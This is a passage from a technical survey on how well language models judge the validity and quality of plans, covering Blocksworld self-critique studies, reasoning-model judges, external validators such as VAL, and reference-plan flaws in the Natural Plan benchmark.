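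These results describe the worst case over all possible tasks, and particular families of tasks can be much easier. Bylander points out that every block-stacking task can be solved by putting all the blocks on the table and then building the required towers from the bottom. With the three blocks, this method gives the six-action plan. But finding the shortest plan is NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems), even for blocks.

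Checking that a plan is the shortest is harder than checking that it works, because the checker has to rule out every shorter plan. Lin and colleagues show that checking optimality is coNP-complete. A single shorter plan is enough to prove that a plan is not optimal, but in general there is no known short proof that it is. There is a short proof for the three blocks. A must move to get onto B, B must move to get onto C, and C must move to free A. Each move takes two actions, so no plan has fewer than six. Larger tasks seldom allow such a proof. A judge prompted to say whether a plan is "efficient" or "the best option" may therefore have a much harder task than one prompted to say whether the plan works.

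Checking validity can be hard too, if a plan must follow a prescribed method as well as reach a goal. In hierarchical planning, the planner starts from broad tasks and breaks them down in permitted ways. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2024) gives the example of leaving home, where the agent can take either the stairs or the elevator. A checker that sees only the final list of actions has to find a permitted breakdown that could have produced it. In *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification*, Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2015) proved that this is NP-complete, even when the actions come in a workable order and even in tasks where no action has preconditions or effects. In such tasks, the only difficulty is reconstructing how the steps fit together. If every permitted breakdown fixes the order of its parts, the problem resembles parsing a sentence and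 is in P. Checking whether an agent's actions followed an approved procedure can be the harder kind of problem when several tasks overlap.

### Is checking easier than producing?

People often defend model judges by arguing that checking a solution is easier than finding one, so a model should be able to judge plans it could not have written. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) makes the general argument that a model must find a whole chain of deductions to produce a solution, but need only check that each link holds to verify one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes three versions of this gap: a factual one, as when people recognise a name they couldn't recall; a computational one, between searching for a solution and checking it; and an aesthetic one, as when people prefer work they could not have made.

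The computational version holds for VAL, which has a complete model of the task and applies it without mistakes. A language model that reads a plan in prose usually has neither advantage. It must recover the rules from a description that may leave some out, then track the state and apply the rules at every step without being swayed by how reasonable the plan sounds. The complexity results count the steps of an ideal procedure but don't establish that a given model follows it. Results on finance questions also give reason for doubt, since judges graded poorly on questions they could not answer themselves.

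*Systematic Analysis of LLM Contributions to Planning* (2024) tested the argument on tasks whose solutions are easier to verify than to find. The models struggled to tell whether a course timetable respected limits on time and capacity, a check that a short program could do. They did worse on travel plans, where they could not even reliably tell which of two plans was better.

Those models are from 2024, but newer work suggests that limited general ability is only part of the problem. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training models to produce better solutions did not bring a matching improvement in checking them, even on the same task. Training them only to check their solutions did improve the solutions they produced. If checking were simply the easier part of producing, training models to produce better solutions should have improved their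 checking as well.

Length is a further obstacle. Transformers are the design behind today's language models, and earlier theoretical work had shown that a restricted kind can in principle verify classical plans. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) examined what standard transformers learn and found that, in classical planning tasks, they failed to apply it to plans longer than those in training. So a model may check short plans well and still fail on long ones of the same type.

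How a task is described also matters. Huang and Zhang had models translate descriptions of block-stacking and delivery tasks into PDDL so that an ordinary planning program could solve them. The models did best when the description spelled out every precondition and effect, and did worse the more it resembled the way people talk. A natural description might say that the arm can hold only one block at a time and leave the reader to infer that picking up a block means the arm is no longer empty. People fill in such gaps without noticing, but a judge that fails to fill one in checks the plan against the wrong rules.

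*How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025, since updated to cover models from 2026) provides related evidence about writing plans. It tested eight models on four kinds of task, including block-stacking. About a third of all attempts yielded no usable plan. Among the rest, the share of valid plans was 23% when the prompt stated the rules in ordinary language with one worked example, 39% when it also asked for the state after each action, and 58% when it stated the rules in PDDL. A judge also needs exact rules and a running record of the state, so its prompt should probably supply the rules and request the record.

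A more thorough remedy is to have the language model write the formal model of the task and leave the checking to a program. This prevents bookkeeping errors, but the language model can still misread the task. In Huang and Zhang's most explicitly worded block tasks, GPT-4o wrote PDDL that a planning program could solve in 64 of 100 cases. Of the resulting plans, 60 were correct under the true rules, and the other four were valid only in GPT-4o's version of the task. GPT-4o-mini often wrote PDDL that was solvable but wrong.

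### How far a bad plan is from a good one

A validator's verdict is all or nothing. The failed block plan and a page of gibberish both count as invalid, although a person could fix the first by adding two actions at the start. Researchers have proposed several measures of how nearly right an invalid plan is. On the failed plan, with the six-action plan as the reference, they give the following:

| Measure | Failed plan |
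|---|---|
| Share of actions that the arm can carry out before the first violation | 2 of 4 |
| Share of goal facts true when the plan stops | 1 of 2 |
| Edits that turn the plan into the reference | 2 |
| Share of actions that appear in the reference in any position | 4 of 4 |

All four make the plan look half right or better. But when the plan stops, B is on C and C is on A, and the arm needs eight actions to take that tower apart and build the right one. It started only six actions from the goal, so carrying out the "correct" half of the plan is worse than doing nothing. The number of edits is useful to someone who can still revise the plan, but once a robot has begun, the remaining distance to the goal is what matters.

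Armony and colleagues combine several measures into one score between 0 and 1. A valid plan scores the length of the shortest valid plan divided by its own length, so the eight-action plan gets 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75. For an invalid plan, the main part of the score is

length factor × (action similarity + overlap) ÷ (2 × number of actions).

The failed plan has four actions instead of six, so its length factor is 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67. Each action matches one in the reference but in a different position, so each scores 0.5, for a total of 2. The overlap is 4, because all four actions appear in the reference as an unbroken run. The result is 0.67 × (2 + 4) ÷ 8 = 0.5. The full method then averages this with the score the plan could reach if a program shifted its actions and swapped the names of its objects.

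In 58.3% of the invalid plans that Armony and colleagues collected, the first action was impossible, so most were not near misses. Graded measures also showed differences between models that had the same share of valid plans. On satellite-scheduling tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Sol each produced valid plans 39% of the time, but 97% of GPT-6 Sol's plans could at least run from start to finish without breaking a rule, compared with 74% of Claude Opus 4.8's. GPT-6 Sol's plans also needed fewer edits on average (8.4 against 13.3).

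The choice of reference plan can change such scores a great deal. Armony and colleagues normally compared each plan with the most similar of five good plans, then repeated the analysis using a single shortest plan as the reference. On the harder set of block tasks, the average score went from 0.43 to 0.73 and the average number of edits from 9.5 to 6.2, although the plans were the same and 30% were valid in both analyses. Scores on the other four sets of tasks barely changed. A score of 0.6 for an invalid plan therefore has no fixed meaning, even when a program computes it. A judge's score of six out of ten is even harder to interpret, because there is no formula to examine.

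### What no validator can check

A validator can enforce only what someone has written into its model. The survey *PlanGenLLMs* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mentions a plan for baking a cake for people with diabetes, which must avoid sugar even if the recipe's formal rules don't require it. The block task could also have unstated constraints. If A is too heavy for B to support, the six-action plan will end in a collapse even though it is valid in the formal model. A judge with general knowledge may notice this problem, which VAL cannot, if someone has told it what the blocks are made of.

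Preferences are harder to write down than physical rules. Howey and colleagues observed that people who plan real operations have goals that are political, ambiguous, secret or liable to change, and that no planning language can express some of them. Two travellers can want different things from the same valid itinerary. When a request is ambiguous, even a benchmark's label can be disputed. Quality also varies by degree and along several dimensions. The six-action block plan is better than the eight-action one if only time matters, but most plans trade time against cost, risk and comfort, and there is no neutral way to weigh these against each other.

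Some plans depend on facts that nobody knows yet. Classical planning assumes that each action has a known effect, but a gripper can drop a block, a train can be late, and an experiment in a research proposal may show that the idea behind it was wrong. A plan's success or failure therefore doesn't prove that it was sensible or careless.

According to Wei and colleagues, researchers use human graders or model judges when a task has no validator or has many acceptable solutions. A judge can be tested most strictly on tasks that a program could have graded, but people most want one for tasks where its mistakes are hardest to detect. For plans between these extremes, the division of labour that Howey and colleagues proposed for space missions still makes sense. If someone can model the essential parts of a task, a validator can determine whether the plan is possible, and people or a judge can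 then decide whether it is good.

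## Block-stacking plans judged by a model and checked by a program

Blocksworld, the standard set of block-stacking tasks, makes it easy to tell when a model has misjudged a plan. The rules are few and explicit, and the program VAL can check any plan against them, so whenever the model and VAL disagree, the model is almost certainly wrong. Researchers at Arizona State University ran two such tests with GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, and it judged poorly. Newer models have done much better, but on tests that reveal less about their mistakes.

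### GPT-4 and its own plans

Many researchers hoped that a language model could improve its answers by criticising them and trying again. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested this on 100 random Blocksworld tasks, with GPT-4 as both planner and judge. The planner's prompt contained the rules in English, one solved example and the new task. The judge's prompt contained the rules, the task and the proposed plan, and the judge had to classify the plan as valid or invalid and explain any fault. If the judge rejected the plan, its explanation went back to the planner, which wrote a new plan. The loop ended when the judge accepted a plan or after 15 rounds. The program VAL then checked the final plan for each task.

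| | Judge accepted | Judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 55 valid plans | 54 | 1 |
| 45 invalid plans | 38 | 7 |

GPT-4 judged 61 of the 100 plans correctly. Accepting every plan would have been correct for 55, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.15. GPT-4 almost never rejected a valid plan, but it accepted 84% of the invalid ones.

The 84% probably overstates how often GPT-4 accepted invalid plans. The loop stopped at the first acceptance, so the table includes every plan that GPT-4 accepted, but it includes a rejection only where the loop ran out of rounds. The loop averaged 3.48 rounds per task, so GPT-4 must have judged about 350 plans and rejected about 250 that the table leaves out. If all of those were invalid, it accepted only 38 of about 290 invalid plans, or 13%. The true rate could be anywhere between 13% and 84%. The missing rejections don't affect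 the failure rate among accepted plans, which was 38 of 92, or 41%.

Valmeekam and colleagues also measured how often each set-up produced a valid plan. GPT-4 produced one on 40 of the 100 tasks with a single attempt, on 55 with itself as the judge, and on 88 with VAL as the judge. The planner was the same throughout, so the gap between 55 and 88 measures how many fewer valid plans resulted from GPT-4's wrong verdicts and poor explanations as a judge. The rise from 40 to 55 may be due as much to the extra attempts as to the judge.

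### The same task with meaningless names

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested GPT-4's verdicts outside the loop as well, which avoids the counting problem. They used four tasks that a program can judge correctly. The Game of 24 involves combining four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Graph colouring involves colouring a set of points so that no two connected points match. The other two tasks were Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld.

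Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules of Blocksworld but replaces the names with unrelated words. Putting down a block becomes "succumb", for example, and the requirement that the arm be holding the block becomes "pain". The prompt still states every rule, so the new names would make a judge less accurate only if it relied on what it had read about blocks instead of applying the rules. VAL's verdicts don't depend on the names.

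For each version, GPT-4 judged 500 plans: 100 correct plans, 100 with an impossible action, 100 that ran to the end but missed the goal, 100 random sequences, and 100 that GPT-4 had written itself. The table shows how often its verdict was right.

| Plans | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Correct plans | 78 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| GPT-4's own valid plans | 53 of 55 | 0 of 3 |
| Plans with an impossible action | 70 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
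| Plans that miss the goal | 98 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| Random sequences | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| GPT-4's own invalid plans | 28 of 45 | 97 of 97 |

In Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 accepted only 2 of 397 invalid plans, but it also rejected 100 of 103 valid ones. Its accuracy was 79.6%, while a judge that rejected every plan would have scored 79.4%. Kappa is about 0.04, so despite the high accuracy, GPT-4's verdicts agreed with the program's only slightly more often than expected by chance.

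The paper's figures for ordinary Blocksworld are inconsistent. Its main table gives an accuracy of 71.8%, or 359 of 500, but lists only 88 errors (64 invalid plans accepted and 24 valid plans rejected), which would leave 412 correct verdicts. The breakdown by kind of plan gives 427 correct, with 49 invalid plans accepted and the same 24 valid ones rejected. Accuracy was therefore probably 82% or 85%, with a kappa between 0.62 and 0.67. GPT-4 rejected about 15% of valid plans and accepted between 14% and 19% of invalid ones, a rate near the bottom of the range that the 2023 results allow.

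GPT-4 was more lenient with its own plans. It accepted 17 of its own 45 invalid plans (38%) but only 32 of the 300 that the researchers constructed (11%). Part of the difference must come from the random sequences, which are easy to reject. But even among plans that contained an impossible action, it accepted a larger share of its own (15 of 40) than of the researchers' (30 of 100). It also accepted nearly all its own valid plans but only 78% of the other valid ones, perhaps because the tasks it could solve were easier.

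The judge gave wrong reasons for many of its correct verdicts. When a plan contained an impossible action, the judge had to name the first such action and the precondition it violated. It rejected 70 of the 100 constructed plans with an impossible action, but gave the right explanation for only 8. It also rejected 98 plans whose only fault was missing the goal, but identified that fault in only 12. These explanations would have given little help to a developer who wanted to repair the plans.

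### Criticism, better feedback or just more attempts

Stechly and colleagues then ran the full loop on 100 problems of each type, for up to 15 rounds, with different judges. They also tried resampling, in which GPT-4 gets the original prompt repeatedly, with no record of its earlier attempts, until a program accepts an answer. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Set-up | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
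|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Program says only right or wrong | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Program names the first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Resampling, up to 15 attempts | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Resampling, up to 25 attempts | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |

With GPT-4 as the judge, performance was worse than with a single attempt on every task except Blocksworld. In graph colouring, the loop kept discarding good answers and ended on worse ones. When tested separately on that task, GPT-4 rejected 96% of correct answers. A sound program accepts the first correct answer, so it can't discard a good answer and end on a worse one.

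Resampling did about as well as most of the loops with feedback, and the researchers conclude that the gains come mainly from making many guesses and having a sound verifier choose among them. They give little attention to an exception, Blocksworld, where naming the first error raised the success rate from 60% to 87%, well above the 72% that GPT-4 reached with 25 fresh attempts.

Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict had mixed effects. In the Game of 24, the judge's accuracy rose from 87% to 99% and the loop's success rate rose from 3% to 32%. In Blocksworld, GPT-4 accepted fewer invalid plans (26 of 345) but rejected more valid ones (37 of 155), and the loop's success rate barely changed. In Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 still rejected about 73% of valid plans.

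### Let the model propose and a program check

Subbarao Kambhampati, a co-author of both studies, argues that language models should propose plans and external verifiers should check them. He and his colleagues call this design LLM-Modulo. The model writes a plan, the verifier checks it for faults, and the model tries again until a plan passes. A model that is bad at planning may take longer or never produce a plan that passes, but any plan the loop returns is valid according to the verifier.

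For tasks that no single program can fully check, Stechly and colleagues expect plans to be judged by several partial critics, each checking the criteria it has access to, and to pass only when all the critics agree. This guarantee is weaker because an important fault may fall outside what the critics check.

Supporters of LLM-Modulo base their case partly on the view that a language model does something closer to approximately retrieving what it has read than to applying rules. They therefore reject the argument that a model should find checking easier than planning. The collapse in Mystery Blocksworld fits the retrieval view well, because retrieval should work less well without familiar words.

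*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) provides more recent support. It tested four models on 50 tasks in five domains, including Blocksworld and two new ones about hospital beds and computer servers. A hidden formal model determined whether each action was possible. Most of the results concern making plans. The best set-up solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks when it wrote the whole plan in advance, but no set-up solved more than 40% when it acted one step at a time.

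In the study's "Critic" set-up, a second call to the same model reviewed every action before the agent took it. An impossible action ended 66% of attempts at solvable tasks with the critic and 67% without it. The critic did reject some proposals, since 15% of attempts ran out of their allowance of calls with it, compared with 0.6% without it. Success didn't rise for any of the four models. The researchers recommend putting a sound validator between the agent and the world, though they didn't test whether agents would recover after it blocked an action.

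These results are from October 2026, but the models tested were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.0. The researchers deliberately left out models trained for long reasoning. The study therefore extends the earlier findings to more tasks, but it can't test the main objection to Kambhampati's findings, that he used the wrong kind of model as a judge.

### Whether a better prompt is enough

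In the Google DeepMind study *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues dispute the finding that self-criticism fails. Their judge's prompt lists each action's preconditions and effects and tells the model to check the plan step by step, much as VAL does. As in the earlier loops, the next planning prompt includes the rejected plan and the criticism of it.

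With this method, Gemini 1.5 Pro's success on Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks rose from 49.8% to 89.3%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68% to 89.5%. On harder tasks with up to seven blocks, Gemini's rose from 57.2% to 79.5%. When Gemini judged each plan five times and the majority verdict counted, the results came close to those obtained when VAL judged the plans instead. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, did not improve on Blocksworld.

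These figures measure final plans rather than the judge's verdicts, but they still limit how many invalid plans the judge could have accepted. Any invalid plan it accepts in the first round becomes a final answer. If half of Gemini's first plans were invalid, as the 49.8% suggests, and only 10.7% of its final plans were, then Gemini accepted at most about a fifth of the invalid first plans. A model without training in long reasoning could therefore judge short block plans reasonably well if its prompt made it track the state. Step-by-step reasoning had not helped GPT-4's loop in the same way, so the prompt's details, the model, or both must matter.

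### Judges that reason before they answer

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues at J.P. Morgan, 2025) is the most direct test of whether they judge plans better. The researchers used plans from PlanBench, a public planning benchmark whose verification task includes known verdicts. They asked only whether each plan was valid, while the original task also asks why a plan fails. GPT-4o and GPT-5 judged the same plans, with GPT-5 on its "low" reasoning setting. The error rates below are calculated from the precision, recall and share of accepted plans in the paper.

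| Judge | Accuracy | Valid plans rejected | Invalid plans accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 32% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

GPT-5 made about four mistakes per thousand plans, a very different result from GPT-4's. This refutes any general claim that language models can't check formal plans. GPT-4o rejected a third of valid plans and accepted few invalid ones, while GPT-4 in 2023 seemed to err the other way. Anyone who corrects a score for a judge's mistakes therefore can't reuse an older model's error rates, even if the same company made both models.

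The comparison doesn't prove that reasoning made the difference, since GPT-5 is also newer and differs from GPT-4o in other ways. The paper does not give the number of plans, their length or the domain they came from, so the result may hold only for short plans with familiar names. PlanBench has been public since 2023, so GPT-5 may have seen some of its tasks in training.

Two related benchmarks cover a wider range of tasks. *ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024) uses 13 domains, including Blocksworld, package delivery and planetary rovers. In its yes-or-no validation questions, a model judges whether a sequence of actions is well formed, whether an agent can carry it out, or whether it is a plan that reaches the goal. In the multiple-choice version, the model picks which of four descriptions fits the sequence: it contains a malformed action, contains an impossible action, runs but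 misses the goal, or reaches the goal.

The follow-up, *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025), removed the answer options. It replaced one action in a valid plan with an impossible one and had the model give the position of the first action that fails. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later gave the same questions to newer open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The table gives accuracy on the validation questions. The ACPBench prompts included two worked examples.

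| Model | Yes or no | Four options | Find the first impossible action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | – |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 54% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77% | 63% | 48% |
| o1-mini | 82% | 56% | 78% |
| o1-preview | 90% | 63% | 26% |
| GPT OSS 120B | – | – | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | – | – | 93% |

The reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview, both from 2024, beat GPT-4o on the yes-or-no questions by a wide margin. Both did much worse at identifying the exact step that was wrong. o1-preview did so only 26% of the time, though 86% of its wrong answers were off by a single step, some too early and some too late. Its answer was within one step of the right one about 90% of the time, which matches its yes-or-no score. Such a model might be useful for rejecting bad plans, but a program that used its answers to repair them would often change the wrong step.

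Some of the improvement since then may come from higher limits on answer length. A reasoning model that runs out of tokens (pieces of words) before it has checked the plan will score badly, even if it could have judged the plan well. In ACPBench Hard, Kokel and colleagues limited most models to 1,000 tokens per answer and GPT OSS to 4,000. On the earlier benchmark's multiple-choice questions, o1-preview had no limit and used an average of about 5,700. Huang and colleagues allowed Qwen3.5-27B more than 32,000.

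ACPBench Hard also does not test whether a model wrongly finds faults in valid plans, because every sequence contains an impossible action. It would not have revealed that GPT-4 rejects nearly every valid plan in Mystery Blocksworld. Qwen3.5-27B's score of 93% is good evidence that the model can locate a fault, but it does not show how often the model would report one in a valid plan.

Training aimed at these questions can help a much smaller model. Kokel and colleagues trained IBM's Granite 8B on the original ACPBench questions in eight of the domains. Its accuracy on yes-or-no validation rose from 45% to 100% on new questions from those domains, and from 46% to 80% in the five unseen domains. The gain in the unseen domains suggests that the model learned something general about checking plans, though its lower score there suggests that it also learned a good deal about the particular domains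 it was trained on.

### What longer reasoning does not fix

To find the abilities behind these scores, Huang and colleagues tested models from three families on all eight kinds of question in ACPBench Hard, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and fitted statistical models to the pattern of right and wrong answers. Two abilities explained the pattern best. The first, working out whether an action is possible and what it changes, is most of what validation requires, and it improved with model size and with reasoning. The second, working out what can ever happen from a given state, hardly improved with either.

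With reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B found the first impossible action in a plan 93% of the time. But it was right only 57% of the time when asked to name a fact that could never become true, or say that none existed, and only 7% of the time when asked to name an action that could never become possible, or say that none existed. A judge needs to recognize such facts and actions to decide whether a goal is reachable at all, and probably also to decide whether a much better plan exists. A high score on validating plans is therefore weak evidence that a model can make either judgment.

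The newer results also complicate the case for external verifiers. For a new task, a language model may have to write the formal model that the verifier needs. Ramani and colleagues had GPT-5 translate each plan and its rules into code for a program that checks such models. The program returned no verdict for 7% of plans and was 95.9% accurate on the rest, while GPT-5 was 99.6% accurate when it read the plans and answered directly. With GPT-4o's translations, the program returned no verdict for a third of plans and was 52% accurate on the others.

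Qwen3.5-27B had a similar problem. When Huang and colleagues had it write a program to explore the possible states of the task, its validation score fell from 93% to 55%. Across the whole benchmark, its final answer was right whenever its program had explored the states correctly, but the programs often described the wrong task. VAL, used with a formal model that experts have written and tested, remains the best judge of whether a block plan is valid. When the only formal model is one that a language model has just written, having a strong reasoning model read the plan may be more accurate.

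None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026 as judges. The newest proprietary judge among them is GPT-5, from 2025. Huang and colleagues left out GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 because of cost and so that others could reproduce their work. Current models very likely judge short block plans at least as well as GPT-5 did. That doesn't settle whether they also accept valid plans when the names are meaningless, but rerunning the 500 Mystery Blocksworld plans from 2024 would be a cheap way to find out.

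## Schedules and trips compared with a single reference plan

Work meetings and holiday itineraries have no standard formal model like the one for block-stacking. Each task is a paragraph of ordinary English, and the benchmark usually supplies one reference plan to grade against. In a December 2025 study, revised in 2026, La Malfa and colleagues at the University of Oxford had a language model compare plans with such references. When they inspected the tasks by hand, they found that some references were wrong or misleading, so the study's scores depend on the quality of the references as well as the plans.

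### How the Oxford team graded plans

The study presents a planning system that combines language models with ordinary planning software. A coordinating model translates a request in English into PDDL, the formal language that validators read. Other language models check and repair the PDDL, for example by fixing its syntax or making sure the times are consistent. A planning program then finds a plan, and a final module translates it back into English. The team compared this system with the same models answering on their own.

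The tasks came from PlanBench and Natural Plan. Zheng, Mishra and colleagues built Natural Plan at Google DeepMind (*NATURAL PLAN*, 2024). It has 1,600 trips through three to ten European cities, 1,000 days of meeting friends around San Francisco, and 1,000 work meetings to fit into people's calendars. The prompt includes the flight connections, travel times or calendars, so the model doesn't need tools.

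The judge, GPT-5-mini, read each plan in English and decided whether it matched the benchmark's reference plan. A judge that only looks for a match cannot reliably recognize a correct plan that differs from the reference. GPT-5-mini was also one of the planners being tested, so it graded some of its own plans.

The Oxford system had validators, including VAL, but they could check a plan only against PDDL that a language model had written, possibly with errors, so the team needed a check from outside the system. The judge read the plan in English, so a mistake in the final translation also counted against the plan.

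### Grading the same plans three times

The team had the judge grade the same GPT-5.4 outputs three times, so all the variation between gradings came from the judge. GPT-5.4's success rates varied by 6.8 percentage points on average and 12 at most when it answered on its own, and by 3.7 points on average and 10 at most when it worked inside the team's system.

These figures understate how often individual verdicts changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If the judge accepts 50 of 100 plans in one round and 57 in the next, it may have changed only seven verdicts, or it may have changed 47, accepting 27 plans it had rejected and rejecting 20 it had accepted. A five-point gap between two planners, each graded once, could come from the judge alone.

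The test measures repeatability, not accuracy. If the reference plan sets a meeting for 9:30 and another plan proposes 10:00, which suits everyone equally well, a judge may wrongly reject the second plan all three times. Averaging the three gradings would reduce random variation but not this kind of error.

For the same reason, the smaller variation for the team's system doesn't show that the judge graded it more accurately. One module writes all of the system's final plans, so their wording may be more uniform and easier to compare with a reference. Success rates near 0% or 100% also have less room to vary.

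### Six correct times, one reference

Zheng, Mishra and colleagues intended each trip and calendar task to have exactly one solution, which makes grading simple. For the calendar tasks, they tried to rule out other solutions by adding requests to meet as early as possible or to avoid certain hours. La Malfa and colleagues found that several reference plans for the calendar tasks give only one meeting time when others are also correct.

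The sample calendar task in the Natural Plan paper has this fault. Harold and Patrick need to meet for half an hour on Monday between 9:00 and 17:00. Harold is free all day, and Patrick's schedule allows them to start at 9:30, 10:00, 12:00, 13:30, 14:30 or 16:30, counting only times on the hour or half-hour. The request doesn't require the earliest time, but only 9:30 matches the reference plan.

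Other calendar tasks have only one answer. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2025) gives an example in which James and John need to meet for an hour, and the only hour when both are free is 13:30 to 14:30.

How much the fault lowers a model's score depends on which times the model tends to propose. A model that picked one of Harold and Patrick's six times at random would have a five-in-six chance of losing the point, while one that always proposed the earliest time would never lose it. The models in the Oxford study did very well on calendar tasks, so either few tasks have the fault or the models usually choose the listed time.

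### A travel day that counts twice

Natural Plan's trips depend on a counting rule that the request doesn't state. Suppose a traveller wants a six-day trip with three days in Prague and four in Vienna, which add up to seven. Natural Plan counts the travel day as a day in both cities, so the trip fits. La Malfa and colleagues report that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini count it only for the city the traveller leaves.

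| Day | What the traveller does | Natural Plan's count | GPT-5's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stays in Prague | Prague | Prague |
| 2 | Stays in Prague | Prague | Prague |
| 3 | Flies from Prague to Vienna | Prague and Vienna | Prague |
| 4 | Stays in Vienna | Vienna | Vienna |
| 5 | Stays in Vienna | Vienna | Vienna |
| 6 | Stays in Vienna | Vienna | Vienna |
| Total | | Prague 3, Vienna 4 | Prague 3, Vienna 3 |

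The traveller does the same things in both cases, but by GPT-5's count the plan is a day short in Vienna. No itinerary could satisfy that count, because seven days of stays can't fit into six days if each day counts once. A planner that counts this way has to break part of the request or reply that the trip is impossible.

A careful planner could infer from the numbers in a request that travel days count twice. Natural Plan's sample trip has five days in Helsinki, five in Barcelona and six in Florence, which makes 16 days of stays in a 14-day trip. The two extra days correspond to the two flights. But as La Malfa and colleagues point out, the rule makes little sense if getting from one city to the next takes ten hours.

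Models that review plans can get the same rule wrong. Zheng, Mishra and colleagues had models look for errors in proposed trips and correct them. GPT-4 rejected the correct plan for the 14-day trip because the stays added up to more than 14 days (it miscounted the total as 15 instead of 16). Its revision cut one day from Helsinki and one from Florence. Gemini 1.5 Pro objected that the plan used day 5 for two things.

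This kind of self-correction sharply reduced every model's accuracy, and the researchers suggest that the stronger models were overconfident. Another possible cause is the missing rule about shared travel days. The prompt for writing plans included five solved examples with shared travel days, but the prompt for reviewing plans had no examples.

### Why one model scored 5% and another 98%

On trip planning in the Oxford study, GPT-5.4 scored 5.3% and Gemini-3-flash scored 98.4%. The counting rule could explain this gap, because every Natural Plan trip has at least three cities and therefore at least two travel days, and a model that always counted each travel day only once would fail nearly every task. The judge's inconsistency is far too small to explain the gap, and a difference in planning ability alone is unlikely to explain it, since both models are capable.

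But the study doesn't establish that this is the cause. Its evidence about counting concerns GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, so it is only an inference that GPT-5.4 counts the way they do and that Gemini-3-flash doesn't. The calendar prompt that La Malfa and colleagues print has no solved examples. If their trip prompts had none either, nothing showed the models how to count a travel day.

On trips, the coordinating model's second most frequent choice of helper was the one that checks for inconsistencies between the request and its formal versions. Requests whose stays don't seem to fit into the trip might well lead to that choice, but ordinary translation errors could too.

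The judge, GPT-5-mini, could also have been at fault, since it counts travel days once when it plans. But it accepted nearly all of Gemini-3-flash's plans, so it probably didn't count them that way when it had a reference plan to compare with.

Older results show that a model can score this badly for more than one reason. In the original tests of Natural Plan, GPT-4o scored 3.7% on trips, even with five solved examples in the prompt. Of the ten errors Zheng, Mishra and colleagues examined, seven involved flights that didn't exist and three involved wrong dates.

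The wrong-date error they print looks like a counting error. The request was for an eight-day trip, with four days in Berlin, three in Munich and three in Dubrovnik. GPT-4o put Munich on days 4 to 7 and Dubrovnik on days 7 to 10, and called each a three-day visit. That is correct if a travel day counts only for the city the traveller leaves, but it makes the trip two days too long, one for each flight. Sorting GPT-5.4's errors this way would show how many come from counting and how many from poor planning. A simpler test would be to state in the prompt that a travel day counts for both cities, and run GPT-5.4 again. *Roles with Rails* (Ge and Guo, 2026) includes such a sentence in some of its Natural Plan prompts.

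### How Natural Plan scores plans without a judge

Natural Plan's own scoring method uses a program instead of a language model. The program searches the response for dates, places and times in a fixed format. For calendar tasks, the day, start time and end time must all match the reference exactly. For trips, as *Object Aligner* (2026) also describes, the cities must be in the same order as in the reference, and each stay must be the same length.

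Ge and Guo write these rules out as formulas. The program works out the length of each stay from the flight days:

length of stay = last day − first day + 1.

A travel day is the last day in one city and the first day in the next, so the formula counts it for both. For the six-day trip to Prague and Vienna, it gives these results:

| Plan | Days in Prague | Days in Vienna | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
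| Fly on day 3, finish on day 6 | 3 | 4 | Correct |
| Fly on day 3, finish on day 7 | 3 | 5 | Wrong |
| Fly on day 2, finish on day 6 | 2 | 5 | Wrong |

A planner that counts the travel day only for Prague would probably produce one of the two wrong plans, either making the trip longer or leaving Prague early.

For the San Francisco meetings, the program instead follows the plan step by step, checks the travel times, the waiting and each friend's hours, and stops at the first error. It marks the plan correct if the plan contains as many valid meetings as the reference, whichever friends they are with.

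In the sample task, the traveller can meet John in the morning. Joseph is available from 4:15 to 6:30 in the afternoon and needs 105 minutes, while Andrew is available elsewhere from 4:30 to 6:15 and needs 30 minutes. The meeting with Joseph must start by 4:45 and can't end before 6:00, so there isn't time to meet Andrew before or after it. In the reference plan, the traveller meets John and Joseph. Meeting John and Andrew would also mean seeing two friends, so the program would accept that plan, but a judge that looked for a match with the reference would have to reject it.

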